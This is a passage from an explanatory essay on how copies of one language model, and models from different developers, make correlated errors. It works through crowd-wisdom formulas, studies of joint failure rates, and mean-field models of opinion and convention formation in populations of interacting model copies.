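If the official answer to a question is wrong, every copy that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions on which the models agreed closely with one another but differed from the official answer by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. They found 29, or 5.5 percent of the total. Four of these had answers that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Leaving out all 29 reduced the average size of the models' shared error by only 5.3 percent. The audit misses wrong official answers on questions where the models disagree with one another, so the true effect may be somewhat larger.

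Zhang and Martinez found some human labels hard to defend but did not check the labels systematically, so annotators' mistakes may account for some of the correlation they reported. Such mistakes can't explain why copies also failed together in the Hanabi experiments, because the experimenters assigned the conventions themselves, which makes the answer key correct by construction.

A third objection is that small models may not represent the best ones. The models that answered the Fermi questions are far less capable than the best models, and they ran with extended reasoning off and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Within this range, size made no obvious difference. The 70-billion-weight Llama model had the highest ρ, and in the classification study the two most correlated models under the standard prompt had 1 billion and 26 billion weights.

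The Hanabi experiment includes much stronger models, and their errors were more alike. Beaumaster and Schrater also ran Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort on 125 games. It used 13 times as many tokens per answer but was no more accurate about players who had received hints, and three copies were worth 1.10 independent readers instead of 1.11. This evidence comes only from Hanabi, with essentially one prompt. Extended reasoning might do more on Fermi questions, where a copy can check one estimation method against another.

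A high correlation also does less damage when errors are rare. Errors were more correlated among copies of Opus 5.5 than among copies of GPT-5.4-mini, but three Opus copies were still all wrong together less often, because each was right more often. A population that switches to the better model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain are more likely to be shared by everyone.

### One person who guesses many times

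A fair comparison needs to show how much people gain from numbers. In the last weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors to Dutch casinos could win a share of €100,000 by guessing how many small objects were in a large plastic champagne glass. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed almost 1.2 million guesses, including many from people who guessed more than once. They took logarithms and split the error of guess j by person i into three parts:

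x(i, j) = μ + u(i) + v(i, j)

Here μ is the average error of the whole population, u(i) is one person's bias, and v(i, j) is the noise in a single guess. Averaging many guesses by one person removes only the noise, while averaging over many people also removes their individual biases.

Asking the same person again helped very little. An unlimited number of guesses by one player would be about as accurate as the average of 1.4 single guesses by different players. Waiting between guesses helped somewhat, because two guesses by the same person had a correlation above 0.8 when made at the same moment but about 0.5 when made several weeks apart. With long enough delays, unlimited guesses by one person would be almost as accurate as the average of single guesses by two people. Copies don't benefit from waiting, since a fresh copy next month starts from the same weights unless the operator has changed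 the model.

The published averages imply that the error common to all players made up roughly 1, 5 and 11 percent of the squared error of a single guess in the three years. Averaging one guess from each of thirty players would have given a typical error 60 to 80 percent smaller than a single player's, close to the reduction Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated for copies without a shared error. For copies answering questions about containers, however, the shared error typically made up 76 percent of the variance.

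This baseline rests on three questions about the same kind of container, so it cannot show how often a human crowd is badly wrong. In 2015 the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 86 percent too high and more accurate than only about half of the individual guesses. People can also lose some of their independence by talking. In the forecasting records that Beaumaster and Schrater used, pairs of forecasters from one team, who could see each other's predictions, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Pairs who shared only the same training showed no such increase.

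### From shared errors to shared stances

All of these measurements require questions with a right answer. Whether euthanasia should be legal has no agreed right answer, so there are no errors to correlate. On such questions, the counterpart of a shared error is a shared stance, the position that copies of one model tend to take. This stance sets the mean m(q) of the copies' starting opinions on question q.

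For any given question, copies should answer as independently when it is contested as when it is factual, because their random draws are separate. But the figure of 0.906 does not apply to contested questions. If a model answered yes half of the time on every contested question, its copies would have no shared stance, even if they made nearly identical mistakes about piano tuners.

In these experiments, the copies came closest to a shared stance when judging Hanabi players who had received no hint, about a quarter of the total. The transcript contained no evidence about these players' conventions, so a copy could only guess. Opus 5.5 answered "A", the first convention on the list, 89 percent of the time. We can infer from the overall results that three copies were all wrong about such a player in roughly 38 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for three people tossing coins. When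 Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions of A and B, the preference mostly stayed with the label. At maximum reasoning effort, it weakened to 69 percent.

Copies can therefore lean the same way without any evidence to mislead them. But a model's preference for the first item on a list is weak evidence of its stance on euthanasia, so researchers have to measure stances with contested questions, which need no answer key. They could ask many copies many such questions, using prompts that real users write, and compare the variance in answers between questions with the variance within each question. They could also compare each result with a survey. If a model answers yes 95 percent of the time on an issue that divides the public evenly, a population of its copies contains far less disagreement than the public does, even though no copy has made a factual mistake.

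## Whether mixing different models restores independence

When teammates in the Hanabi experiment ran on different Claude models instead of copies of one, about three quarters of their joint failures remained. But those models all came from one company, and models from different companies might have less in common. If their mistakes were independent, a population split among several of them could regain the benefit of a large crowd.

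### Two levels of correlation

Suppose a crowd contains K copies of each of M models, and every answer's error has the same variance σ². Let ρ_within be the error correlation between two copies of the same model, and ρ_between the correlation between copies of different models. The variance of the crowd's mean is σ² times the average correlation over all pairs of answers, counting each answer's pair with itself. Any given answer forms one pair with itself (correlation 1), K − 1 pairs with copies of the same model, and (M − 1)K pairs with copies of other models. The variance of the mean is therefore

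σ² [1 + (K − 1)ρ_within + (M − 1)K ρ_between] / (MK)

As K grows, the share of σ² that remains tends to

ρ_between + (ρ_within − ρ_between)/M

More copies remove the noise in individual answers, and more models remove the errors peculiar to each model. Neither removes ρ_between.

On Fermi questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič measured correlations of 0.906 within models and 0.591 between them. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports a range of 0.70 to 0.95 for the first of these on the same kind of question. With 0.906 and 0.591, the formula gives:

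| Models, with many copies of each | Share of variance that remains | Effective number of answers | Typical error, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.34 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.53 | 81% |
| 15 | 0.61 | 1.63 | 78% |
| Unlimited | 0.59 | 1.69 | 77% |

So adding four models helps more than adding any number of copies, but the whole crowd is still worth only about one and a half independent answers. The table also leaves out overall bias. All 15 models in that experiment overestimated on average, so mixing them would not cancel the bias either.

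The formula assumes that the models are equally accurate. If they aren't, an equal mixture can be worse than its best member. At these correlations, averaging the best model with a second one helps only if the second model's typical error is less than about 20 percent larger than the best model's. Consistent with this, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of copies, but no mixture significantly beat the most accurate model.

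Mixing leaves closure intact, since the mean-field description needs only a separate starting distribution for each model.

### The same wrong answer

When two models are both wrong but disagree, a vote may still recover the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, using existing records of multiple-choice tests from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if models picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

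Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models may also favour certain answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found such a preference across 24 models, but it depended mainly on one very small model, so it probably doesn't explain most of the overlap in wrong answers.

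More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models shared a developer. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer. A population that switches to the best model from each company may therefore gain less variety than we would expect from the number of companies.

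Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used 20 different models, about 20 percent got none. If they all used a single model, they would all reject the same 75 percent. Mixing models therefore excluded far fewer people than using one model would, but far more than independent rankings would. Some of those excluded may have been unsuitable for the job.

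In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 2.6.

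The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and its best member on 71.8 percent. On two similar sets of 1,000 items, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped, even when Kohli used the right answers to estimate the weights.

By the same measure, panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people, because the right answer was whatever most annotators chose, so a large human panel could not be wrong as a group. Kohli also estimated that the panel of models would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the judges had erred independently on items of similar difficulty. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the shortfall. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people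 disagreed, and models may find different items difficult.

### Questions that every model misses

The average error correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often a large group fails together. For example, there could be two pools of 67 models in which each model is wrong on 24 percent of questions. In the first pool, every model is wrong on the same 5 percent of questions, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability 0.2. In the second, each model errs independently with probability 0.414 on half of the questions and 0.066 on the other half. In both pools, any two models are wrong together on 8.8 percent of questions, which is an error correlation of 0.17. But all 67 are wrong together on 5 percent of questions in the first pool and practically never in the second.

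Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail at once. This rate limits every method of choosing among the models' answers, because when all the answers are wrong, neither a vote nor a perfect referee can pick a right one.

To measure the rate, Chen gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them answered 330 of the problems, and on 17 of these (5.2 percent) every model was wrong. A common statistical model gives each answer a hidden score, partly shared among the AI models, and counts the answer as wrong if the score falls below a threshold. When Chen fitted a model of this type to the pairwise correlations, it predicted that all 67 would fail together on only 2.1 percent of the problems. Its predictions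 were accurate for pairs but became worse as the group grew. Even this type of statistical model implies a limit on how accurate a crowd can be, as Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) show in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. If each AI model is right 80 percent of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best possible combination of an unlimited number of models still errs about 12 percent of the time.

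Seventeen is a small number of problems, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Errors in the answer key or the automatic grading may account for some of the seventeen. Chen had already replaced one grader that marked down models with wordy answers.

Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failure, because with enough models one will probably guess correctly. Chen tested 52 models on 130 graduate-level science questions with answer options and found no question that all of them missed. When Chen removed the options from 79 questions from the same collection and had five language models grade the replies, every model missed the same 10. People usually ask chatbots questions without listing possible answers, so the second format is closer to ordinary use.

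### Similar text from different models

Many requests have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and examined 25 of the models in detail, collecting 50 answers from each model to each request. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then compared the lists to score how similar two answers were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average.

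These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request still had a median similarity of about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, and the pairs Jiang and colleagues measured did so two to three times as often. Some repetition remains after allowing for the shared topic, but less than the raw scores suggest.

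Schaeffer and colleagues measured variety more directly, by counting ideas. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither team had a usable sample of human answers, so we don't know whether people's answers would have been more varied. Averaged over all topics, the most common idea made up 48 percent of the answers that could be classified. Prompts that asked for less predictable metaphors reduced that share to about 35 percent but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

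Similar text also doesn't prove a shared stance. Two essays on euthanasia may use nearly the same words and reach opposite conclusions.

### Why different models overlap

Researchers have suggested that different companies' models behave alike because the companies train them on much of the same public text, use similar methods to make them helpful, and build them on similar architectures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives all three as possible reasons for error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three companies' models on forecasting questions, but tests none of them. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote. They call the causes unclear because companies keep the details of training secret.

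Sharing a developer seems to explain little of the similarity in models' errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers. The three most similar pairs all came from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a developer and sharing a base architecture were each associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, which is also modest compared with the 42 percent average.

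Ambiguous questions and wrong official answers may cause some of the shared mistakes, as they may among copies. They probably account for a growing share of the remaining mistakes as models improve, which could make accurate models look more alike even if they had learned from different texts. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one respect, such as two models with the same architecture but no training text in common. Comparing commercial models cannot separate the causes, because those models differ in many ways at once.

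### When a mixture beats the best model

Mixing models is most likely to help when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from the best model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.80, with three from a group of models of similar accuracy, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42. The mixture was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average and was ahead in all 60 random splits of the data. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. When Chen formed groups of three without matching the models for accuracy, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones.

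The case for mixing is stronger in forecasting. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, combined five forecasts on each of 113 questions about world events. The best team used four models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points.

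The search for the best team allowed at most three forecasts per model, so it could not have chosen five copies of one. A separate test that varied the weights of three models freely also favoured a mixture. But Aitchison and colleagues chose the weights and measured the gain on the same questions, which exaggerates the benefit, and they gave no confidence intervals. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a program trained to combine 15 models' probability estimates. The program gave more weight to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', and a model's accuracy was almost unrelated to its weight.

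Simple voting makes poorer use of these differences. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models determine the outcomes of 1,189 past events from the same search results. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4 percent of the time and the best model 82.4 percent, a difference of 12 events. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) examined all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models. A majority vote beat the best member in 10 percent of the groups, or 19 percent when the best member was chosen using a different set of questions. In every group, another member correctly answered some questions that the best one missed, but the vote usually failed to select those answers.

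Disagreement between models can still warn that an answer may be wrong. In Kota's data, the models were unanimous and highly confident on 47 percent of the questions, and they were right on 97.9 percent of those. Kohli's panel was right on 91 percent of the items on which all nine judges agreed and on 63 percent of the others. Copies of one model that share a mistake rarely disagree, so they rarely provide this warning.

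Mixing models may do more to steady a crowd's average from one occasion to the next than to bring it closer to the truth. The faulty updates to GPT-4o and Grok each reached only one company's copies. Suppose the agents in the linear model with common noise are divided equally among M models, and each model receives its own independent shocks. The shocks then add ν²t/M to the variance of the average opinion, instead of ν²t. With ν = 0.01 and t = 100, using five models instead of one cuts the shocks' contribution to the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.045. As long as the companies' changes are independent, adding more models keeps shrinking this contribution toward zero. The benefit would be smaller if a popular new training method shifted several companies' models in the same direction.

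## Populations of copies that influence one another

When copies read and answer one another's messages, as accounts in an online discussion do, a slight bias in their shared weights can grow with every exchange. A mean-field equation can describe this growth if we know the rule by which each agent responds to what it reads. Modellers have to guess this rule for people, but researchers studying copies of a language model can obtain it from the model itself.

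### Two words and a short memory

The naming game is a standard model of how a group comes to share a convention, such as a name for a new object, with nobody in charge. People have played it in laboratories, and in 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in *Science Advances* that groups of language-model agents also settle on a common word. A group could favour one word even if its members had no preference when asked individually. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines how this effect depends on the number of agents.

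At each step of their game, a program pairs two agents at random. Each chooses one of two words, such as "her" and "his", without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. The prompt contains the agent's last five encounters, including both players' words and the points, followed by a question about which word the player should choose next. It includes nothing about the partner changing or a larger population, so no agent is trying to bring about a general consensus.

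Each of the two players says one of two words, so an encounter has four possible outcomes. A memory of five encounters can therefore take 4⁵ = 1,024 forms. Agents have shorter memories early in the game, and including these brings the number of possible memories to 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365.

For each of these memories, Flint and colleagues read the model's probability of choosing each word, at a temperature of 0.5. These probabilities are enough to simulate tens of thousands of copies without running the language model again. The researchers did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words. Every population consisted of copies of a single model.

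### An equation for 1,365 memories

Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. In a very large population these shares follow the mean-field equation

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

One unit of time is the period in which each agent has one encounter on average. Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents from memory state k, because every encounter changes what an agent remembers. The double sum adds the agents whose latest encounter put them in that state.

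The equation relies on two independence assumptions. The first, in the product xᵢxⱼ, is that the memories of two agents who meet are independent, as Boltzmann assumed for the velocities of molecules. The second is in Pₖ. If q(i) is the probability that an agent with memory i says the first word, both agents say it with probability q(i)q(j), as Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper. This is correct only if the two copies make separate random draws given their memories.

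The fixed points of the equation are the populations in which the shares no longer change. In nearly every case the team solved, the only fixed points were the two unanimous populations, in which every agent remembers and repeats the same word. A fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. The starting populations that lead to a given fixed point form its basin of attraction.

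A simpler game shows how basins decide the outcome. In each round, every agent hears the words of three randomly chosen agents and repeats the majority word, with one exception: an agent who hears one A and two Bs still says A one time in ten. If x is the share of agents who say A in one round, the share in the next round is

x³ + 3x²(1 − x) + 0.3x(1 − x)²

The terms are the probabilities that a copy hears three As, that it hears two, and that it hears one and says A anyway. The share of copies saying A stays the same at 0, 7/17 (about 0.41) and 1. Above 7/17 it rises to 1, and below 7/17 it falls to 0.

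Suppose that each agent says A with probability one half before it hears from any others. A very large population then starts at 0.5, which is in the basin of A, and passes 99 percent A in the eighth round. A small population may by chance start below 0.41, outside that basin, with a probability of 15 percent for 24 agents, 4 percent for 100, and about one in 100 million for 1,000. A large population therefore always ends up saying A, although its agents have no initial preference. It would do so even if the agents slightly preferred B at first and only 45 percent said A in the first round.

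### How a slight leaning becomes a certainty

Flint and colleagues found the same effects in simulated populations of 24 copies. With "American" and "Mexican", interaction amplified a bias: copies of Llama and GPT-4o leaned towards "Mexican" before interacting, and populations settled on it more often than individual copies chose it. With "White" and "African", interaction created a bias towards "African" in populations whose copies had no initial preference. With "straight" and "gay", interaction reversed a bias: copies initially leaned towards "straight", but most populations settled on "gay". For Llama, this reversal appeared only with six or more agents.

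The first answer of an isolated copy therefore predicts poorly what a population will do. For "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same initial tendency, but populations of Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". The initial tendency sets only the starting point, while the boundary between the basins depends on how copies respond to mixed experience, which a test with an empty memory can't measure. In a classical naming game, by contrast, agents have a bias that doesn't change with memory, so interaction can only amplify it.

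GPT-4o's choice between "White" and "African" shows the effect of size:

| Agents | Runs that ended with "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100%, to three significant figures |

According to the stability calculations in the 2025 version, both unanimous populations are stable in this case. If a thousand copies of GPT-4o all said "White", they would go on saying it. GPT-4o populations reach "African" because they start with empty memories, which puts them in that word's basin of attraction. Llama's reversal, by contrast, happens because unanimity on "straight" is unstable, so a few agents who say "gay" are enough to draw a large population away from it.

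The population size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. Two copies of Llama are enough for "short" and "tall", but for "Black" and "White", populations of Qwen remained somewhat unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. In populations below the threshold, early chance choices can fill most agents' memories with the less favoured word before the model's preference for the other word takes effect.

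Some populations never agreed. With "less" and "more", both unanimous states are unstable for Llama, and large populations stayed mixed. The simpler game behaves the same way if agents who hear a single word that differs from the rest repeat it more than one time in three. Each word reaches three listeners on average, so whichever word is rarer then becomes more common. Large Llama populations also failed to agree on "old" or "young". A few small Qwen populations failed to agree on "husband" or "wife", while large ones reliably agreed.

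Closure holds in this game, although the equation has to track 1,365 shares. There is also a fixed limit above the threshold, because every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. A larger population removes the chance variation that could have produced a different result, leaving only the bias that all the copies share. Neither word is right or wrong, so there are no errors to cancel. If one word were a false answer to a factual question, the same equation would apply, and a larger population that started in that answer's basin of attraction would be more certain to adopt it.

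### How far the result reaches

The simulation assumes that copies choose their words independently, given their memories. To check this, Flint and colleagues also ran populations in which the language model wrote a new answer at every encounter. They tested Phi-4 with two pairs of words and Llama with one, and the results closely matched the simulations. The comparison is fairly coarse. Each population size had 50 direct runs for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama, so the standard error of a percentage can be as large as 7 points for Phi-4 and 11 for Llama.

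A more precise test used Phi-4 and the 64 possible memories of exactly three encounters. For each memory, the team collected 1,000 written answers and compared them with the probability read from the model. Four of the 64 comparisons showed a difference at the 5 percent significance level, and about three would be expected by chance. This is good evidence that the simulation reproduces how separate copies answer. It does not test the other assumptions, because the direct runs also paired agents at random and kept the weights and instructions fixed.

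If a service stored one answer per prompt, all the agents in the simpler game would give the same answer in the first round, because they all send the same prompt. That answer would be A or B with equal probability, and the population would stay unanimous. The simulation avoids this by storing probabilities, from which each agent draws its own answer.

The results also depend on whether agents are paired at random. Cau and colleagues placed their debating copies on networks with different degrees of homophily, the tendency of similar agents to be connected. Low homophily brought the two camps into contact and helped opinions converge, while high homophily could keep the camps apart. On such a network, two agents with the same opinion are not equally likely to change it if one is surrounded by allies and the other by opponents, so a mean-field equation needs at least a separate distribution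 for each camp. Telling agents how opinion was divided among their neighbours also changed the results, by an amount that depended on the model.

The third condition is that nothing changes for all the copies at once. In a population with two stable conventions, the effect of an update depends on its timing. Suppose an operator replaces the model in the simpler game with one that has the opposite bias, so that an agent who hears one B and two As says B one time in ten. A now wins only if more than 59 percent of the agents say it. A population that starts after the update will end with B. But if the update comes in the fourth round or later, at least 66 percent of the agents already say A, and A still wins, even under the new model. Two populations that start a few rounds apart can therefore settle on opposite words and keep them.

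The choice of words, by contrast, is probably not essential. Flint and colleagues found the same growth in certainty with other memory lengths, temperatures and payoffs, and also when agents gave short reasons for their choices, which is closer to a discussion. They have not yet established whether reversals also occur when agents give reasons.

### When every agent sees the whole group

Another experiment seems to contradict the naming game results, because agreement broke down in larger groups. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) gave one agent at a time a list of all the others, each with a random name and its current opinion, and asked the agent which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the two opinions were meaningless letters, k and z. Each group started evenly divided.

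Models tended to favour one label, and they strongly preferred "yes" to "no". With letters as labels, the preference was small, and the program removed it by swapping the letters at random between steps. The experiment therefore measures only conformity, without the shared bias that decided the outcome of the naming game.

Let m be the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

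P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0 they choose at random. The same formula describes a simple magnet whose atoms each respond to the average of all the others. If each agent updates once per unit of time on average, the mean-field equation is

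dm/dt = −m + tanh(βm)

With β below 1, the group stays evenly divided. With β above 1, it moves to a majority on one side.

Complete agreement requires a much larger β. When all agents hold the same opinion, an agent that updates chooses the other one with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, about N·e^(−2β) therefore switch per round. This number is below one only if β exceeds ½ ln N, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

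Larger groups thus need a stronger majority force, but for most models the measured force weakened as the list grew longer. It fell below the required force at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Beyond that size, a group would need an exponentially long time to agree. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force stayed above the required level up to 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024. The more capable ones could agree in larger groups, so the limits for current models are probably higher.

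Part of the conflict with the naming game comes from different definitions of agreement. De Marzo and colleagues require every agent to hold the same opinion. Flint and colleagues count a population as agreed if at least 98 percent of recent encounters produced a match. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents departs from the convention 1 percent of the time. About 98 percent of encounters still match, but all 1,000 agents agree in only about one round in 23,000.

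In the naming game, an agent sees five encounters whether the population has ten members or ten thousand, so its rule of behaviour doesn't depend on population size. An agent that reads the full list receives a different prompt in a larger group, so its rule changes with N. The classical theorems assume that populations of different sizes follow the same rule. If β changes with the length of the list, each population size has its own equation, and a measurement on 50 agents can't be applied to 5,000.

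In these groups, a fixed limit can also fail without any common shock. According to the equation, a group that starts exactly balanced stays balanced, but this balance is unstable if β is above 1. Random choices create an imbalance of about 1/√N, which grows at the rate β − 1. With β = 2, the imbalance becomes substantial after roughly 3.5 rounds in a group of 1,000 and 7 rounds in a group of a million. A larger group takes longer to tip, but either side is still equally likely to win.

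In a large population, a small shared bias would decide that toss. Suppose the weights give one option a head start of 0.02 in m. Among 100 agents, chance imbalances are about 0.1 and can outweigh this bias. Among a million, they are about 0.001, so the favoured option wins almost every time. In ordinary use no program swaps the labels, so large populations of copies are more likely to behave as they do in the naming game.

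### A pull towards the model's own view

On political questions, copies seem to be drawn less to one another than to a view that the model already favours. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, gave 30 copies of one model assigned opinions on climate change, vaccines or gun control, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The copies read samples of their neighbours' posts and wrote their own, and software scored the opinion in each post. The team then fitted several classical models to the results. The fullest version, leaving out an optional preference for like-minded neighbours, is

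zᵢ(t+1) = c₁zᵢ(t) + c₂z̄ᵢ(t) + c₃zᵢ(0) + c₄b

Here zᵢ(t) is the opinion of agent i, and z̄ᵢ(t) is the average opinion of its neighbours. The four coefficients add up to 1. The third term represents stubbornness by pulling the agent towards its initial opinion, and the fourth pulls it towards a position b that is the same for every agent. DeGroot's model uses only the first two terms.

Adding the shared position b reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by 81 to 88 percent for Llama 3.1 and by 56 to 66 percent for Qwen3, on runs not used for fitting. For Gemma 3, it helped on two of the three topics. Stubbornness and a preference for like-minded neighbours made little difference. For stubbornness, c₃ never exceeded 0.04, which is surprising because the prompts repeatedly reminded agents of their assigned opinions.

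In the equation fitted to Llama on gun control, the strongest pull is toward the shared position, which is 0.85. The coefficient for that pull is 0.289, compared with 0.038 for the initial opinion and 0.004 for neighbours. The equation predicts that the group will end at 0.64 if every agent starts at −1, the bottom of the scale, and at 0.87 if every agent starts at 1, the top.

Probine and colleagues also fitted equations with no influence between agents, and these predicted best for several combinations of model and topic. Copies may therefore appear to persuade one another when each would have reached the same opinion alone. Similarly, in the estimation experiment, copies that revised their answers alone improved at least as much as those that debated. To find out whether conversation has any effect, researchers need a comparison group whose members don't communicate.

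In some cases, influence between agents was not negligible. For Gemma on gun control, the coefficient for neighbours was 0.165, nearly equal to the 0.172 for the shared position. The test data included only eight starting distributions for each model and topic. The value of b may also partly reflect the software that scored the posts or the wording of the prompts, since anything that shifts all the scores towards one value would look like a shared opinion.

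*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the weights cause the pull. Two copies with assigned opinions spent five rounds discussing one of twelve statements, on subjects from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi. In most cases both moved towards a common position, often after a single exchange. That position was usually close to the model's answer when it had no assigned opinion. When the team trained versions of one model, Mixtral, on Telegram messages that expressed different attitudes to climate change, the position the copies moved towards shifted with the training.

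Some models tended to agree with whatever statement they were asked about, which can pull copies towards a common position even if it doesn't reflect their view on the subject. Brockers and colleagues detected this tendency by also asking about the opposite statement, which a copy with a consistent view should reject if it agreed with the first. The tendency was strong in Llama and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. In those two models, the partner's opinion also mattered at least as much as the model's default view. But their opinions moved less than those of the other models, so the partner's larger relative influence doesn't mean that it changed opinions much.

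The shared position b acts like the private anchors that keep a mean-field prediction accurate for all time, but every agent has the same anchor. With a coefficient of 0.29, a group moves half the distance to b in about two steps. A simulated public made of copies will therefore tend to lose the disagreement the researcher initially gave it.

### Fitting the equation to a hundred agents

Few populations are as simple as those in the naming game, where researchers can list every possible memory. In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) instead estimated a mean-field equation from observed behaviour. Their 100 agents, all copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read different documents and worked together to answer a question. The equation tracks the shares of agents that answer correctly, answer wrongly, or say they don't know. It tracks these shares separately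 for each number of neighbours an agent can have.

The team fitted the equation to the first 150 interactions and compared its predictions with the observed share of correct agents. The correlation averaged 0.93 over ten runs, or 0.90 when they derived the agents' choices from an economic model of utility, which needs fewer parameters. This supports closure in a setting much closer to practical use than the naming game. But 150 interactions are only one or two per agent, and a correlation can be high even if the predicted share is consistently too high or too low. Each forecast used early data from the same question, so the test doesn't show that the equation could predict the outcome on a new question.

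In further experiments, Jain and colleagues used up to 500 agents, most of them copies of Llama 3.1 8B. About a third of the agents received a document with the correct answer. For questions about novels and recent news, larger networks usually did better. For questions about facts that had changed after the model's training data ended, larger networks ended with a smaller share of correct agents. On those questions, all the copies had learned the same outdated answer, and the agents with better information had to overcome it.

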